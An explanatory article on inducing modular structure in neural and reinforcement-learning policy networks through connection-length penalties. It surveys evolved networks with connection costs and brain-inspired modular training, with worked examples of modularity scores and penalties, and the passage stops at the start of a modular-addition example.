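# Penalising long-distance weights to make reinforcement-learning policy networks split into modules

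## Policy networks, modules and penalties on weights

A policy network is the neural network that chooses the actions of an agent, such as a robot or a character in a game. Usually every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, and training leaves no visible division of labour among them. One way to change this is to give each neuron a position in space and add a training penalty that grows with the length of each connection, much as longer nerve fibres take more energy and space in a brain. With this penalty, some policy networks split into modules, which are groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the rest of the network. Each module handles one part of the task, such as movement along one axis.

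The main reason for wanting modules is to make a policy easier to inspect. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, argue that explaining a policy neuron by neuron scales badly, because a large network has too many neurons and a single one seldom means anything by itself. Policies built as decision trees also become hard to explain once they have too many nodes to read. If a person knew that one group of neurons handles left and right and another handles up and down, they could audit the two separately, or disable one and watch what the agent stops doing. For networks with thousands of neurons, this is still mostly a hope. The grid-world networks in the study have 64 hidden neurons, few enough to draw on one page, and Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no formal measure of interpretability.

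### How an agent learns to act

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and selects an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. An episode is a complete run of these steps. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot's episode ends when it reaches its goal or falls over.

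The return is the total reward that the agent collects over an episode. Training algorithms usually use a discounted return, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines as the sum of the rewards after multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is below 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at step 3 counts for 0.729, so earlier success adds more to the return. Reported results often leave the discount out. In the grid tasks of Soligo and colleagues, the agent earns 1 for reaching its target and 0 otherwise, so the mean undiscounted return is the success rate. A mean of 0.85, for example, is 85 successes in 100 episodes.

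The policy network in those tasks is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), about the plainest neural network there is. A neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer *l*, *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) writes this as

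$$h^{l} = \sigma\left(W^{l} h^{l-1} + b^{l}\right)$$

where W holds the weights, b the biases, and σ is the activation function. Take a neuron with inputs 2 and −1, weights 0.5 and 0.3, and bias 0.1. Its sum is 1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. A common activation function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is 0.8 as well; with a second weight of 1.5 the sum would be −0.4 and the activation zero. The first layer holds the observation, for instance the coordinates of the goal relative to the agent. The last layer has one neuron per action, and a final step converts their values into probabilities. Two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the size that Soligo and colleagues use, have 1,024 weights between them before anyone counts the inputs and outputs.

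To set those weights, Soligo and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO trains an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy network. The critic estimates how much return the agent will collect from its current state onwards. The algorithm runs the current policy for a while and computes an advantage A for each action taken, which is roughly how much better things went than the critic had predicted. It then adjusts the actor to increase the average of

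$$\min\left(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds r between the two limits. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and that the agent used to move left with probability 0.25 in some situation. If moving left turned out well, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.30 and then stops rising. If it turned out badly, there is nothing more to gain below 0.20. Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and removing it gave −0.39, mostly because one task went very badly. Clipping takes away the incentive for a large change but does not forbid one, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. For the question of modules only the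 actor matters, since it makes the decisions, and Soligo and colleagues put their connection cost on the actor alone.

### Why related neurons end up scattered

If two neurons in the same hidden layer swap places, each keeping its bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function, because every neuron in the next layer adds the same numbers in a different order. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, class this permutation symmetry among the transformations that change a network's parameters but not its function. Two hidden layers of 32 neurons each have about 7 × 10<sup>70</sup> such orderings. Ordinary weight penalties are sums over all the weights, so they are the same for every ordering.

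Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecture that this symmetry is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. A biological neuron has to grow a fibre across the distance to its partner, and the fibre uses energy, takes up space and delays the signal. An artificial neuron has no location, so distance gives no reason to favour one connection over another.

The conjecture covers only part of the problem, though, because the symmetry explains the missing layout but not the missing modules. Reordering the neurons changes how a drawing of the network looks, but not which neurons connect to which. A network with two separate halves keeps them however its neurons are shuffled, even if the drawing no longer shows them. One simple explanation for the missing modules is that training starts from a dense random network and, as long as the outputs are right, does not penalise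 connections between unrelated parts of the computation.

### What penalties do to large and small weights

The standard way to discourage connections is to add a penalty on their weights to the training loss. The penalty strength λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to performance.

The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* shows that under plain gradient descent, the penalty multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below 1 at each step. If the factor is 0.99, a weight of 1 loses 0.01 in a step, while a weight of 0.01 loses only 0.0001. The penalty therefore shrinks weights more slowly as they get smaller, and never brings them to zero.

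The L1 penalty instead adds up the weights' absolute values, so it shrinks every weight by the same amount, whatever its size. If it takes 0.01 off the weight of 1, it also takes 0.01 off the weight of 0.01, which becomes zero. A weight stays nonzero only if shrinking it further would raise the task loss by more than it lowers the penalty. In *L2 and L1 penalties*, Fleuret trained a small image classifier on 1,000 handwritten digits at several penalty strengths. At λ = 0.00005, the L1 penalty set 10.6% of the weights to exactly zero, and the test error was 6.8%, against 6.4% with no penalty. At λ = 0.0002, it set 61.9% of them to zero, and the error rose to 10.1%. L1 makes a network sparse, meaning that few of its weights are appreciably different from zero, but it also reduces performance.

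A network can be sparse without being split into separate modules, as a toy example shows. An agent has four sensors, numbered 1 to 4, in a row at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its two motors are in a second row one unit away, at positions 0.5 and 2.5. The left motor needs the reading of sensor 1 plus the agent's speed, and the right motor needs the reading of sensor 4 plus the speed. Sensors 2 and 3 both report the speed, so each motor can use either one. Let the length of a connection be its sideways distance plus 1 for the gap between the rows, and let its penalty be its length times the absolute value of its weight. Liu and colleagues use this form of penalty, here with their two scale settings both at 1. The four networks compared below all do the job perfectly.

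| Network | Non-zero weights | L2 penalty | L1 penalty | Cost with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split: left motor reads sensors 1 and 2, right motor reads 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Shared: both motors take the speed from sensor 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Averaged: each motor takes half the speed from each of sensors 2 and 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Split as in the first row, but with the two motors in each other's place | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

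The shared network is as sparse as the split one, but it doesn't separate into modules because both motors depend on sensor 2. L1 penalises the two networks equally. L2 is lowest for the averaged network, the most entangled of all, because squaring gives two half-sized weights a smaller total penalty than one whole weight. Only the distance term gives the split network in the first row the lowest penalty, because it adds to the penalty on connections that cross from one side to the other.

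In the last row, the pattern of connections is already right, but the penalty is still twice what it could be. Gradient descent would have difficulty lowering it, since it can only shrink or grow weights and all four of these are needed. Exchanging the positions of the two motors, along with their weights, lowers the penalty from 12 to 6 in one step without changing the behaviour. This is neuron relocation, which Liu and colleagues call swapping.

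Liu and colleagues trained networks on a regression problem whose solution has two parallel parts. An L1 penalty alone gave a reasonably sparse network that was not modular, while weighting the penalty by distance and also swapping neurons produced two visible modules. Soligo and colleagues keep the distance multiplier but apply it inside a logarithm, which pushes small weights towards zero more strongly than large ones.

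A penalty on long-distance weights can only separate the parts of a computation that the task allows to be separate. If the toy agent had only one speed sensor, both motors would have to read it, and a penalty strong enough to cut one of them off would damage the behaviour. Once the separable parts have been separated, a larger λ only reduces performance, and for a large enough λ the network that minimises the penalised loss has no connections at all.

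### Measuring structural modules

A structural module is a group of neurons joined strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. The usual score for a division into such groups is the modularity Q, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced for networks in general. It compares the connections inside the groups with the number to expect if the same nodes had linked up at random. For connections of varying strength,

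$$Q = \sum_{C}\left[\frac{w_C}{m} - \left(\frac{s_C}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

The sum runs over the groups C, m is the total strength of all the connections in the network, and w<sub>C</sub> is the total strength of those inside group C. s<sub>C</sub> is the sum of the strengths of all connections at each node in the group, so a connection inside the group counts twice, once at each end. In a neural network, the strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight, since positive and negative weights would otherwise cancel in the totals.

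In words: for each group, take the share of all connections that lie inside it, then subtract the square of the share of connection ends that belong to it. That square is the share that random linking would put inside the group. Picture six nodes forming two triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, with one extra link between nodes 3 and 4. All seven links have strength 1. Each triangle contains three of the seven links and seven of the fourteen link ends, so

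$$Q = 2\left(\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right) = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.36$$

Weakening the bridge to 0.1 raises Q to 0.48, and removing it raises Q to 0.5. Putting all six nodes in one group gives 0. A bad division, with nodes 1, 2 and 4 in one group and 3, 5 and 6 in the other, gives −0.21, which is worse than chance. The formula doesn't include the nodes' positions in space, so Q can rise under a distance penalty only if the pattern of connections changes.

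Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong community structure typically have a Q between about 0.3 and 0.7, but that range doesn't apply well to every network. The highest possible Q for g groups of equal size is 1 − 1/g, so a division into two groups can never exceed 0.5. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) adds that the highest attainable Q tends to grow with the size of the network, and that random networks can also score very high by chance. A value is therefore meaningful only when compared with the value for a random network of the same size. The random baseline in the formula also assumes that any two nodes might connect, whereas an MLP connects only adjacent layers. According to Soligo and colleagues, searching for the division with the highest Q therefore tends to split a module between layers, so they supplement Q with other measures.

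### Structure without function

A functional module is a group of neurons that does an identifiable part of the task somewhat independently of the rest of the network. A structural module need not be a functional one, and Béna and Goodman (2025) built a counterexample in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*.

Their network has two modules of 25 neurons, each densely connected inside, and each module receives a picture of a different handwritten digit. The correct answer is one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they have the same parity. An obvious and efficient division of labour is for each module to identify its own digit and pass the other a single bit, odd or even. After training, Béna and Goodman froze the network and trained a second one to read the digits from each module's activity. If the modules had specialised, the second network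 could have read each module's own digit from its activity, but little about the other digit. Even with Q above 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5, they found only weak specialisation. Removing a module and correlating the modules' activity also showed that specialisation rose sharply only as Q came very close to its maximum.

Under their formula for Q in this network, a Q of 0.4 corresponds to about 11% of the possible connections between the modules, or some 69 in each direction, though the job needs only one bit. That many connections can carry information about both digits throughout the network.

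Béna and Goodman also found that having fewer connections between the modules, or fewer neurons within them, pushed the networks towards specialisation, which is some reason to expect a penalty on connections to do the same. But they laid out their two modules by hand before training, and modules that emerge during training under a penalty might specialise more or less readily. The way to find out for a policy network is to change the parameters of one module after training, let the agent act, and see whether one kind of behaviour changes while the others stay the same.

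## Evolved networks that pay for their connections

The idea of penalising a network's connections comes from brains, where nerve fibres use up resources. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, cite several studies suggesting that evolution has minimised the total length of wiring in nervous systems, by avoiding long connections or by placing neurons well. The wiring-cost hypothesis is that brains are modular as a side effect of this minimising. If evolution selects against long connections, neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, and clusters form whether or not they are useful in themselves. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a founder of neuroscience, proposed a version of this hypothesis in 1899.

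*The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* points out that in a modular brain, one part can change without disturbing the others, and damage tends to stay in the module where it starts. Clune and colleagues doubt that these benefits are enough to explain how modules arose. Being easy to modify helps a lineage adapt over many generations but does little for the individual animal, so selection for it is indirect and may be weak, whereas using less wiring helps the animal immediately.

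### Early simulations

Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, found that learning networks with such a bias tended to divide a task into subtasks. One task was to report what object a small picture showed and where the object was. Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000), in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, object that Jacobs and Jordan had fixed the neurons' positions in a way that already favoured the split. For example, if the "what" outputs sit on one side and the "where" outputs on the other, a preference for short connections will divide the hidden neurons between them almost automatically. The objection applies to any method that puts neurons in space, because someone has to decide where the inputs and outputs go.

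Clune and colleagues mention a different doubt, that the result did not recur with other learning algorithms, and cite Bullinaria (2001), *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*. But Bullinaria did not test a bias toward short connections, and the neurons in that study had no positions. Bullinaria tested whether separate modules help a network learn the what-and-where task, and found that the answer depended on the error measure. Each network had 18 hidden neurons, and simulated evolution set how many of them connected to the "what" outputs, to the "where" outputs, or to both. Separate groups evolved when the networks learned by minimising the squared error. With cross-entropy, another common error measure, every hidden neuron evolved to connect to both sets of outputs, and these networks learned better than the modular ones.

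Bullinaria later offered an explanation in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*. Under squared error, the correction to an output neuron's weight contains the factor o(1 − o), where o is the neuron's output, between 0 and 1. If the output is 0.99 and should be 0, this factor cuts the correction to about 1% of what cross-entropy would give. An output therefore recovers slowly when learning the other task pushes it to the wrong extreme. Giving each task its own hidden neurons avoids this problem. With cross-entropy the output recovers quickly, so sharing hidden neurons does little harm and leaves more of them for each task.

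Two follow-ups reintroduced connection limits. Bowers and Bullinaria, in *Embryological Modelling of the Evolution of Neural Architecture*, grew networks from a single cell in a simulated three-dimensional space, with genes controlling how cells divided and sent out fibres. The networks were modular only when Bowers and Bullinaria limited the distance over which a fibre could connect to a neuron. With a short limit, far fewer neurons served both tasks, which fits Jacobs and Jordan's result. But good networks then took longer to evolve, and with squared error and the shortest limit, none evolved at all.

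Bullinaria instead capped the share of possible connections that a network could use, without any positions or lengths. The two tasks have nine outputs each. If s is the share of hidden neurons that serve both tasks, and each neuron connects to every output of the tasks it serves, the network uses a share

$$f = \frac{1 + s}{2}$$

of the possible connections from hidden neurons to outputs. A cap of 0.75 therefore leaves room for half of the neurons to serve both tasks, and a cap of 0.5 leaves room for none. In evolved networks with 72 hidden neurons, the number of shared neurons fell almost linearly as the cap came down to 0.5, and stayed near zero below that, even with the more efficient learning algorithm. The only other way for a network to meet the cap, though, was to lose connections at random. Separate modules clearly beat random gaps, but they might not beat a well-chosen sparse network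 that shares some neurons.

### The retina experiment

Clune and colleagues evolved the wiring of their networks. An evolutionary algorithm starts from a population of random networks, scores each one, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. Their networks had eight inputs, which they describe as the pixels of a simple retina. Certain patterns on the left four pixels count as an object, and so do certain slightly different patterns on the right four. The network's output should indicate whether there is an object on both sides, and its performance is the share of correct answers over all 256 possible pictures. Each network has three hidden layers, with at most eight, four and two neurons. Each trial had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. They ran 50 trials with selection on performance alone and 50 with selection on both performance and connection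 cost.

The connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, regardless of their weights. Clune and colleagues placed the hidden neurons where they made this sum smallest. For squared lengths, that puts each neuron at the average position of those it connects to. The pixels sit one unit apart in a row, so a hidden neuron that takes input from two neighbouring pixels sits half a unit from each. Counting only sideways distance and only these two connections, it adds 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to the connection cost. A neuron that takes input from the two outermost pixels, seven units apart, contributes 3.5² + 3.5² = 24.5. Since the layout is always the best available, a network never has a high connection cost just because its neurons are in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues need to swap neurons to get a similar effect in networks that learn by gradient descent.

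Selection treated performance and connection cost as separate measures. On average, only performance counted in three out of four comparisons. In the rest, one network beat another outright only if it was at least as good on both measures and better on one. This is gentler than a penalty with a strength λ, where a large enough saving in connections can make up for worse performance.

| Retina experiment | Performance alone | Performance and cost |
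|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials where the best division into two groups separates left and right pixels | 0% | 56% |
| Trials where one neuron answers the left question perfectly and another the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

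Clune and colleagues call the 56% a measure of functional modularity, but it depends only on which pixels the connections group together. The 39% is better evidence of function because it is based on what individual neurons compute. A large minority of the trials with a connection cost did not produce the expected left-right split.

The networks evolved with a connection cost also performed better, which is a little surprising because selection had a second objective to optimise. The median network without the cost got about five of the 256 pictures wrong. Clune and colleagues suggest that networks with fewer neurons and connections are easier to optimise because they have fewer parameters, and that a mutation in a modular network does less damage outside the part it changes.

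For the adaptation test, they ran more trials until they had 50 perfect networks of each kind, which took 110 trials with the cost and 320 without it. They then changed the question from "both sides" to "either side" and let evolution continue. A neatly modular network can adapt to this by changing one bias. Suppose its last two hidden neurons output 1 if their side has an object and −1 if it does not, and both connect to the output with weight 1. The answer is yes when their sum plus the output's bias is at least zero. With a bias of −1, both sides need an object, and with a bias of 0, one side is enough. At the experiment's mutation rates, about 20 of 1,000 offspring would get this change in the first generation.

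The new question therefore suited separate modules particularly well. The test has another weakness. The networks that had evolved with a connection cost were still subject to it after the question changed, so the comparison of 3 generations with 65 mixes the effect of their structure with the effect of continued selection for low connection cost.

### Counting connections instead of measuring them

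The left pixels sit next to each other, so the modules could have come from the layout, as Di Ferdinando and colleagues suspected of Jacobs and Jordan's modules. Clune and colleagues ran two controls that bear on this. In one, the cost was the number of connections, regardless of length, and Q and performance were still significantly higher than under selection on performance alone. In the other, the cost still depended on length, but they shuffled the positions of the pixels at the start of each trial. The median Q was 0.35 and the median performance 1.0, neither significantly different from the result with the pixels in order.

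In the retina task, sparsity was enough to produce modules without locality. A length-based penalty also produces sparsity, because every connection adds to the total. The left and right questions have no pixels in common, so a connection from a left pixel into the right-hand part of the network is unnecessary, and removing it makes the network both sparser and more modular. Penalising distance can only add something where an entangled solution is as sparse as a modular one. Sparsity alone would fail to produce modules in the toy agent with two speed sensors, for example, because its split and shared networks have the same number of connections.

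A further control used a task with no separable parts: deciding whether any four pixels were on, which needs information from all eight. Penalising connections raised Q here as well, though to a lower level than in the retina task. Clune and colleagues also generated random networks without regard to performance, and found that those with smaller connection penalties tended to be more modular. Q therefore goes up to some extent whenever a network loses connections, even if there is no division of labour. The right baseline for a sparse network is an equally sparse random network, because comparing it with a dense one makes its modules look more impressive than they are.

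Two other explanations failed. Replacing the connection cost with a random number did not have the same effect, so the cost did not work merely by adding a second objective. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove connections as to add them did not lead to fewer connections or to modules. Selection on performance preserves a connection that contributes to a correct answer, however often mutation removes it from some of the offspring.

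### Why performance alone leaves networks entangled

Selection on performance alone never found modular networks, even though they solve the retina task perfectly and adapt faster. To see why, Clune and colleagues mapped which combinations of connection cost and Q allow good performance. There are about 10<sup>90</sup> possible networks, too many to check, so they used a second evolutionary search. It favoured networks that performed well and networks whose cost and Q were far from those of any network already found. After 30 runs, they recorded the best performance for each combination.

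Perfect networks appeared in many parts of the map of cost against modularity (Q), including where cost was high and Q was low. An entangled network that answers every picture correctly scores the same as an equally accurate modular one, so selection on performance alone does not favour the modular one. Below a cost of about 125, however, perfect networks were more modular the lower their cost, and those with the lowest costs were highly modular. Selection for low cost therefore moves a population toward high modularity. Without that selection, many populations stayed in high-cost regions where the search had found no perfect network, which helps explain their lower performance.

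An earlier explanation attributed modules to changes in the task. Kashtan and Alon evolved networks under modularly varying goals, in which the overall problem keeps changing but its subproblems stay the same, as when the retina question alternates between "both sides" and "either side". This produces modules only if the goals change often enough. Clune and colleagues found that a connection cost on a fixed task produced about as much modularity as varying goals did at the best rate of change, and more than they did when the goals changed slowly. Using both gave the highest Q. A connection cost is more convenient for someone who wants a modular network, because it doesn't require knowing the subproblems in advance and designing a series of tasks around them.

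### Agents that learn what to eat

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) evolved agents that, unlike the retina networks, act in an environment and learn from reward during their lives. They tested whether modules reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites the weights that stored an old one.

An agent lives through three years, each with a summer and a winter of five days. Summer and winter each have their own four food items, two nutritious and two poisonous. The agent meets each of the season's items once a day and either eats or leaves it. The poisonous items vary randomly between lifetimes, so the agent has to find out which they are by eating them. When summer returns, the same items are still poisonous, so an agent that remembers them avoids the mistakes of its first summer. The network has four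 inputs for the summer items, four for the winter items, one for reward and one for punishment.

Evolution sets the wiring and decides which neurons are modulatory. A modulatory neuron does not pass on information about food. It controls how fast the neurons it connects to learn. During life, the weight from neuron j to neuron i changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, m_i\, a_i\, a_j$$

where a<sub>i</sub> and a<sub>j</sub> are the two neurons' activations, η is a learning rate of 0.04, and m<sub>i</sub> is the modulatory signal that reaches neuron i, between −1 and 1. Suppose the activations are 1 and 0.8. If m<sub>i</sub> is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.016; if m<sub>i</sub> is −0.5, it falls by the same amount; and if m<sub>i</sub> is 0, it stays as it is. A network can thus keep its winter weights safe during summer, provided that the modulatory signal doesn't reach them or that the neurons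 they connect are inactive. This is reinforcement learning in the broad sense that the agent learns from rewards, but it involves no critic and no gradient descent.

Ellefsen and colleagues evolved 400 agents per trial for 20,000 generations, with 100 trials for each kind of selection. The penalty depended on the number of connections, not their length. Networks evolved with the penalty had a median of 35.5 connections, compared with 82 without it. In 31% of the trials with the penalty, the division with the highest Q put the reward and punishment inputs in a different module from the food inputs. Only 4% of the trials without the penalty produced such a reward-processing module. Even the penalised networks that lacked one had a median Q of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for networks selected on performance alone, a much smaller difference than in the retina task.

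In the test of forgetting, evolved agents had 50 winter days to learn, followed by 20 summer days. Only the best half of the trials were used, because many agents without the connection penalty never learned anything and so had nothing to forget. The agents with the penalty kept more of their winter knowledge and also learned the summer items better. A separate count, over 80 lifetimes, covered seasons whose items an agent knew perfectly and then forgot by the next season. Both kinds of agent had about the same number of these losses, but the agents with the penalty had learned more, so they lost a smaller share.

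Ellefsen and colleagues then repeated the evolution under two altered conditions. On their performance scale, eating everything or nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect agent scores 1.

| Condition | Performance alone | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Learned weights reset to random values at each change of season | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| No modulatory neurons | 0.70 | 0.72 |

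When the weights are reset every season, no agent can remember anything from one season to the next, and the connection cost no longer gives an advantage. This is good evidence that the cost helps by keeping the two seasons from interfering with each other. Agents without the cost even did better with the resets, which suggests that their old memories mostly hurt their performance.

### Whether the modules caused the gains

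The reset experiment shows where the benefit arises, but not that modules produced it. A network with fewer than half as many connections has fewer places where summer learning can overwrite winter learning, whether or not those connections form modules. Across the evolved agents, performance, sparsity and Q all correlated with one another. Ellefsen and colleagues think that sparsity leads to modularity, which reduces forgetting, but they accept that sparsity alone could be responsible.

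Their most direct evidence for modules is that agents with a separate reward-processing module had a median performance of 0.87 over 80 new lifetimes, against 0.80 for the others. But this comparison combines agents from both kinds of selection. By the percentages above, 31 of the 35 agents with such a module evolved with the cost, compared with 69 of the 165 without one. Some of the difference could therefore come from other effects of the cost. Also, the division that would most obviously protect winter memories is between the neurons for summer and those for winter, rather than between reward processing and everything else. The task makes that seasonal division fairly easy, since the two seasons have separate inputs from the start. Ellefsen and colleagues suggest testing skills that share inputs. That harder case is the usual one for a policy network, because several parts of its behaviour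 may depend on the same observation.

Without modulatory neurons, penalising connections still raised Q from 0.26 to 0.33, but performance rose only from 0.70 to 0.72. A higher Q is therefore not enough to improve behaviour much. Separate groups of neurons do little to help a network remember if the learning rule cannot switch learning off in one group while another is learning.

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) kept the connection cost but also selected for low Q. The resulting networks were no more modular than networks selected on performance alone, yet they adapted to a new task faster. Mengistu and colleagues credit hierarchy, meaning small modules that combine into larger ones, but they also note that sparser networks have fewer connections to optimise. At least part of the connection cost's benefit for adaptation therefore does not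 depend on a higher Q, and sparsity as well as modularity may have contributed to the faster adaptation in the retina experiment.

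## Brain-inspired modular training

The penalty that Clune and colleagues used depended on a connection's length but not its weight. That suits evolution, where a mutation adds or removes a whole connection. Gradient descent instead changes weights a little at a time, and shrinking a weight from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves this penalty unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which multiplies each connection's length by the absolute value of its weight, so the penalty falls steadily as the weight shrinks. BIMT also occasionally swaps neurons. Jacobs and Jordan had trained networks with a bias toward short connections three decades earlier, but Liu and colleagues wanted a network that a person could read.

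### Giving each connection a length

The neurons lie on a plane. Neuron j in layer i, which has n<sub>i</sub> neurons, has the coordinates

$$(x_{ij},\ y_{ij}) = \left(\frac{A\,j}{n_i},\ i\,y_*\right)$$

Each layer is thus a row of evenly spaced neurons with width A, and neighbouring rows are y<sub>*</sub> apart. A connection from neuron j in layer i − 1 to neuron k in layer i has the length

$$d_{ijk} = |x_{i-1,j} - x_{ik}| + y_*$$

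which is the sideways distance plus the gap between the rows. An earlier preprint by Liu and colleagues multiplies the sideways distance by A a second time, apparently by mistake, and the journal version corrects this.

Training then minimises

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\left(\sum_{i,j,k} d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}| + \sum_{i,j} y_*\,|b_{ij}|\right)$$

where ℓ<sub>pred</sub> is the prediction error on the task, w a weight and b a bias. A bias counts as a connection with no sideways distance.

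The penalty pulls each weight toward zero with strength λ times the connection's length. With A = 2 and y<sub>*</sub> = 0.1, a connection between directly opposite neurons has length 0.1, and one that also runs 1.5 sideways has length 1.6. The pull on the longer one is 16 times as strong, so it survives only if the task depends on it much more. Setting A to 0 puts all the neurons of a layer at the same point. Every connection then has length y<sub>*</sub>, and the penalty becomes an ordinary L1 penalty, which encourages sparsity but not locality.

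In most of the experiments, λ changed during training. For the symbolic formulas below, it was 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. Presumably this lets the network learn the task before the penalty removes connections, and lets the remaining weights recover afterwards.

### Swapping neurons

A connection can stay long even when a shorter one could serve the same function. For example, a hidden neuron may sit at the left end of its layer while its input and its output are both at the right end. The penalty would be lower if an unused neuron on the right replaced it. But an unused neuron has a bias of zero and incoming and outgoing weights of zero. A small change to an incoming weight doesn't affect the output because the outgoing weights are zero, and a small change to an outgoing weight doesn't affect it because the neuron's activation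 is zero. The gradient of the prediction error is therefore zero for both weights, and the penalty keeps them at zero. Shrinking the weights of the long connections would make the predictions worse, so gradient descent is stuck in a local minimum.

A swap escapes it in one move, because swapping changes the lengths of the connections but not the function the network computes.

For example, suppose a hidden layer has four neurons at positions 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The four inputs are at the same positions, the two outputs are at 1 and 2, and y<sub>*</sub> = 0.1. Neuron P is at 0.5 but works with the input and output at 2. Neuron R is at 2 but works with the input at 0.5 and the output at 1. The table shows the effect of swapping the positions of P and R.

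| Connection | Absolute weight | Length before | Cost before | Length after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input at 2 to P | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.40 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| P to output at 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Input at 0.5 to R | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| R to output at 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | 5.83 | | 0.63 |

At λ = 0.01, the swap lowers the loss by 0.052 without changing any prediction. It also protects the useful weights, because the penalty now pushes them toward zero much less strongly.

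Even a small layer has far too many orderings to try them all. Liu and colleagues therefore look only at the neurons with the strongest connections. The importance score of a neuron is the sum of its absolute incoming and outgoing weights:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{p}|w_{ipj}| + \sum_{q}|w_{i+1,jq}|$$

P scores 2.5 and R scores 1.3. For each of the k highest-scoring neurons in a layer, the procedure considers swapping it with every other neuron in that layer and makes the swap that lowers the cost most, if any would lower it. Liu and colleagues say the work grows as O(nkL), where n is the number of neurons per layer and L is the number of weight layers. This counts the candidate swaps, but working out how much each one lowers the cost also requires adding up the connections of both neurons. To limit the computation, the experiments swapped neurons only once every 200 training steps.

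Swaps can also get stuck, because they rearrange one layer at a time. Suppose a chain of equally strong connections runs from an input on the right, through two hidden neurons on the left in different layers, to an output on the right. Moving just one of the hidden neurons into an unused place on the right shortens one of its connections and lengthens the other by the same amount. The penalty doesn't fall, so the procedure leaves the neuron where it is, although moving both would reduce the penalty a lot.

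### Formulas with known parts

The first experiments used formulas whose structure was known in advance, so that it was possible to check the network against them. In one, the network had four inputs and two outputs:

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$$

The two outputs have no inputs in common. After training with BIMT, the network consisted of two parallel modules, one connected to x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>4</sub> and the other to x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>3</sub>. Di Ferdinando and colleagues had objected that the layout Jacobs and Jordan used already favoured the split. That objection has less force here, because the inputs of the two parts alternated at the start and the procedure could swap inputs and outputs as well as hidden neurons.

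A formula with shared features gave a different structure. The three outputs were x<sub>1</sub>², x<sub>1</sub>² + x<sub>2</sub>², and x<sub>1</sub>² + x<sub>2</sub>² + x<sub>3</sub>². Three separate modules, one for each output, would have to compute six squares. The trained network instead had three active neurons in its second hidden layer, one for each square, and the outputs shared them. Training favours wiring with a low penalty, so it produces separate modules only when sharing neurons would incur a higher penalty.

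The third formula was the distance between two points, √((x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)² + (x<sub>3</sub> − x<sub>4</sub>)²). One hidden layer of the trained network had a single active neuron, and its activation closely followed the quantity under the square root. With so few connections left, Liu and colleagues could write out the arithmetic that the networks used. In the network with two independent parts, the square of x is approximately

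$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x)$$

where σ(z) = z/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) is the activation function. At x = 1 this gives 0.98, and at x = −1 it gives 0.83, so the approximation is rough but recognisable. Few people could extract a formula like that from a dense network by looking at it.

### Three modules that fail together

Modular addition is the best case for testing whether visible modules work independently. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 58 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. For example, 40 + 30 gives 11. The network represents each number as 32 learned values and passes both sets through two hidden layers.

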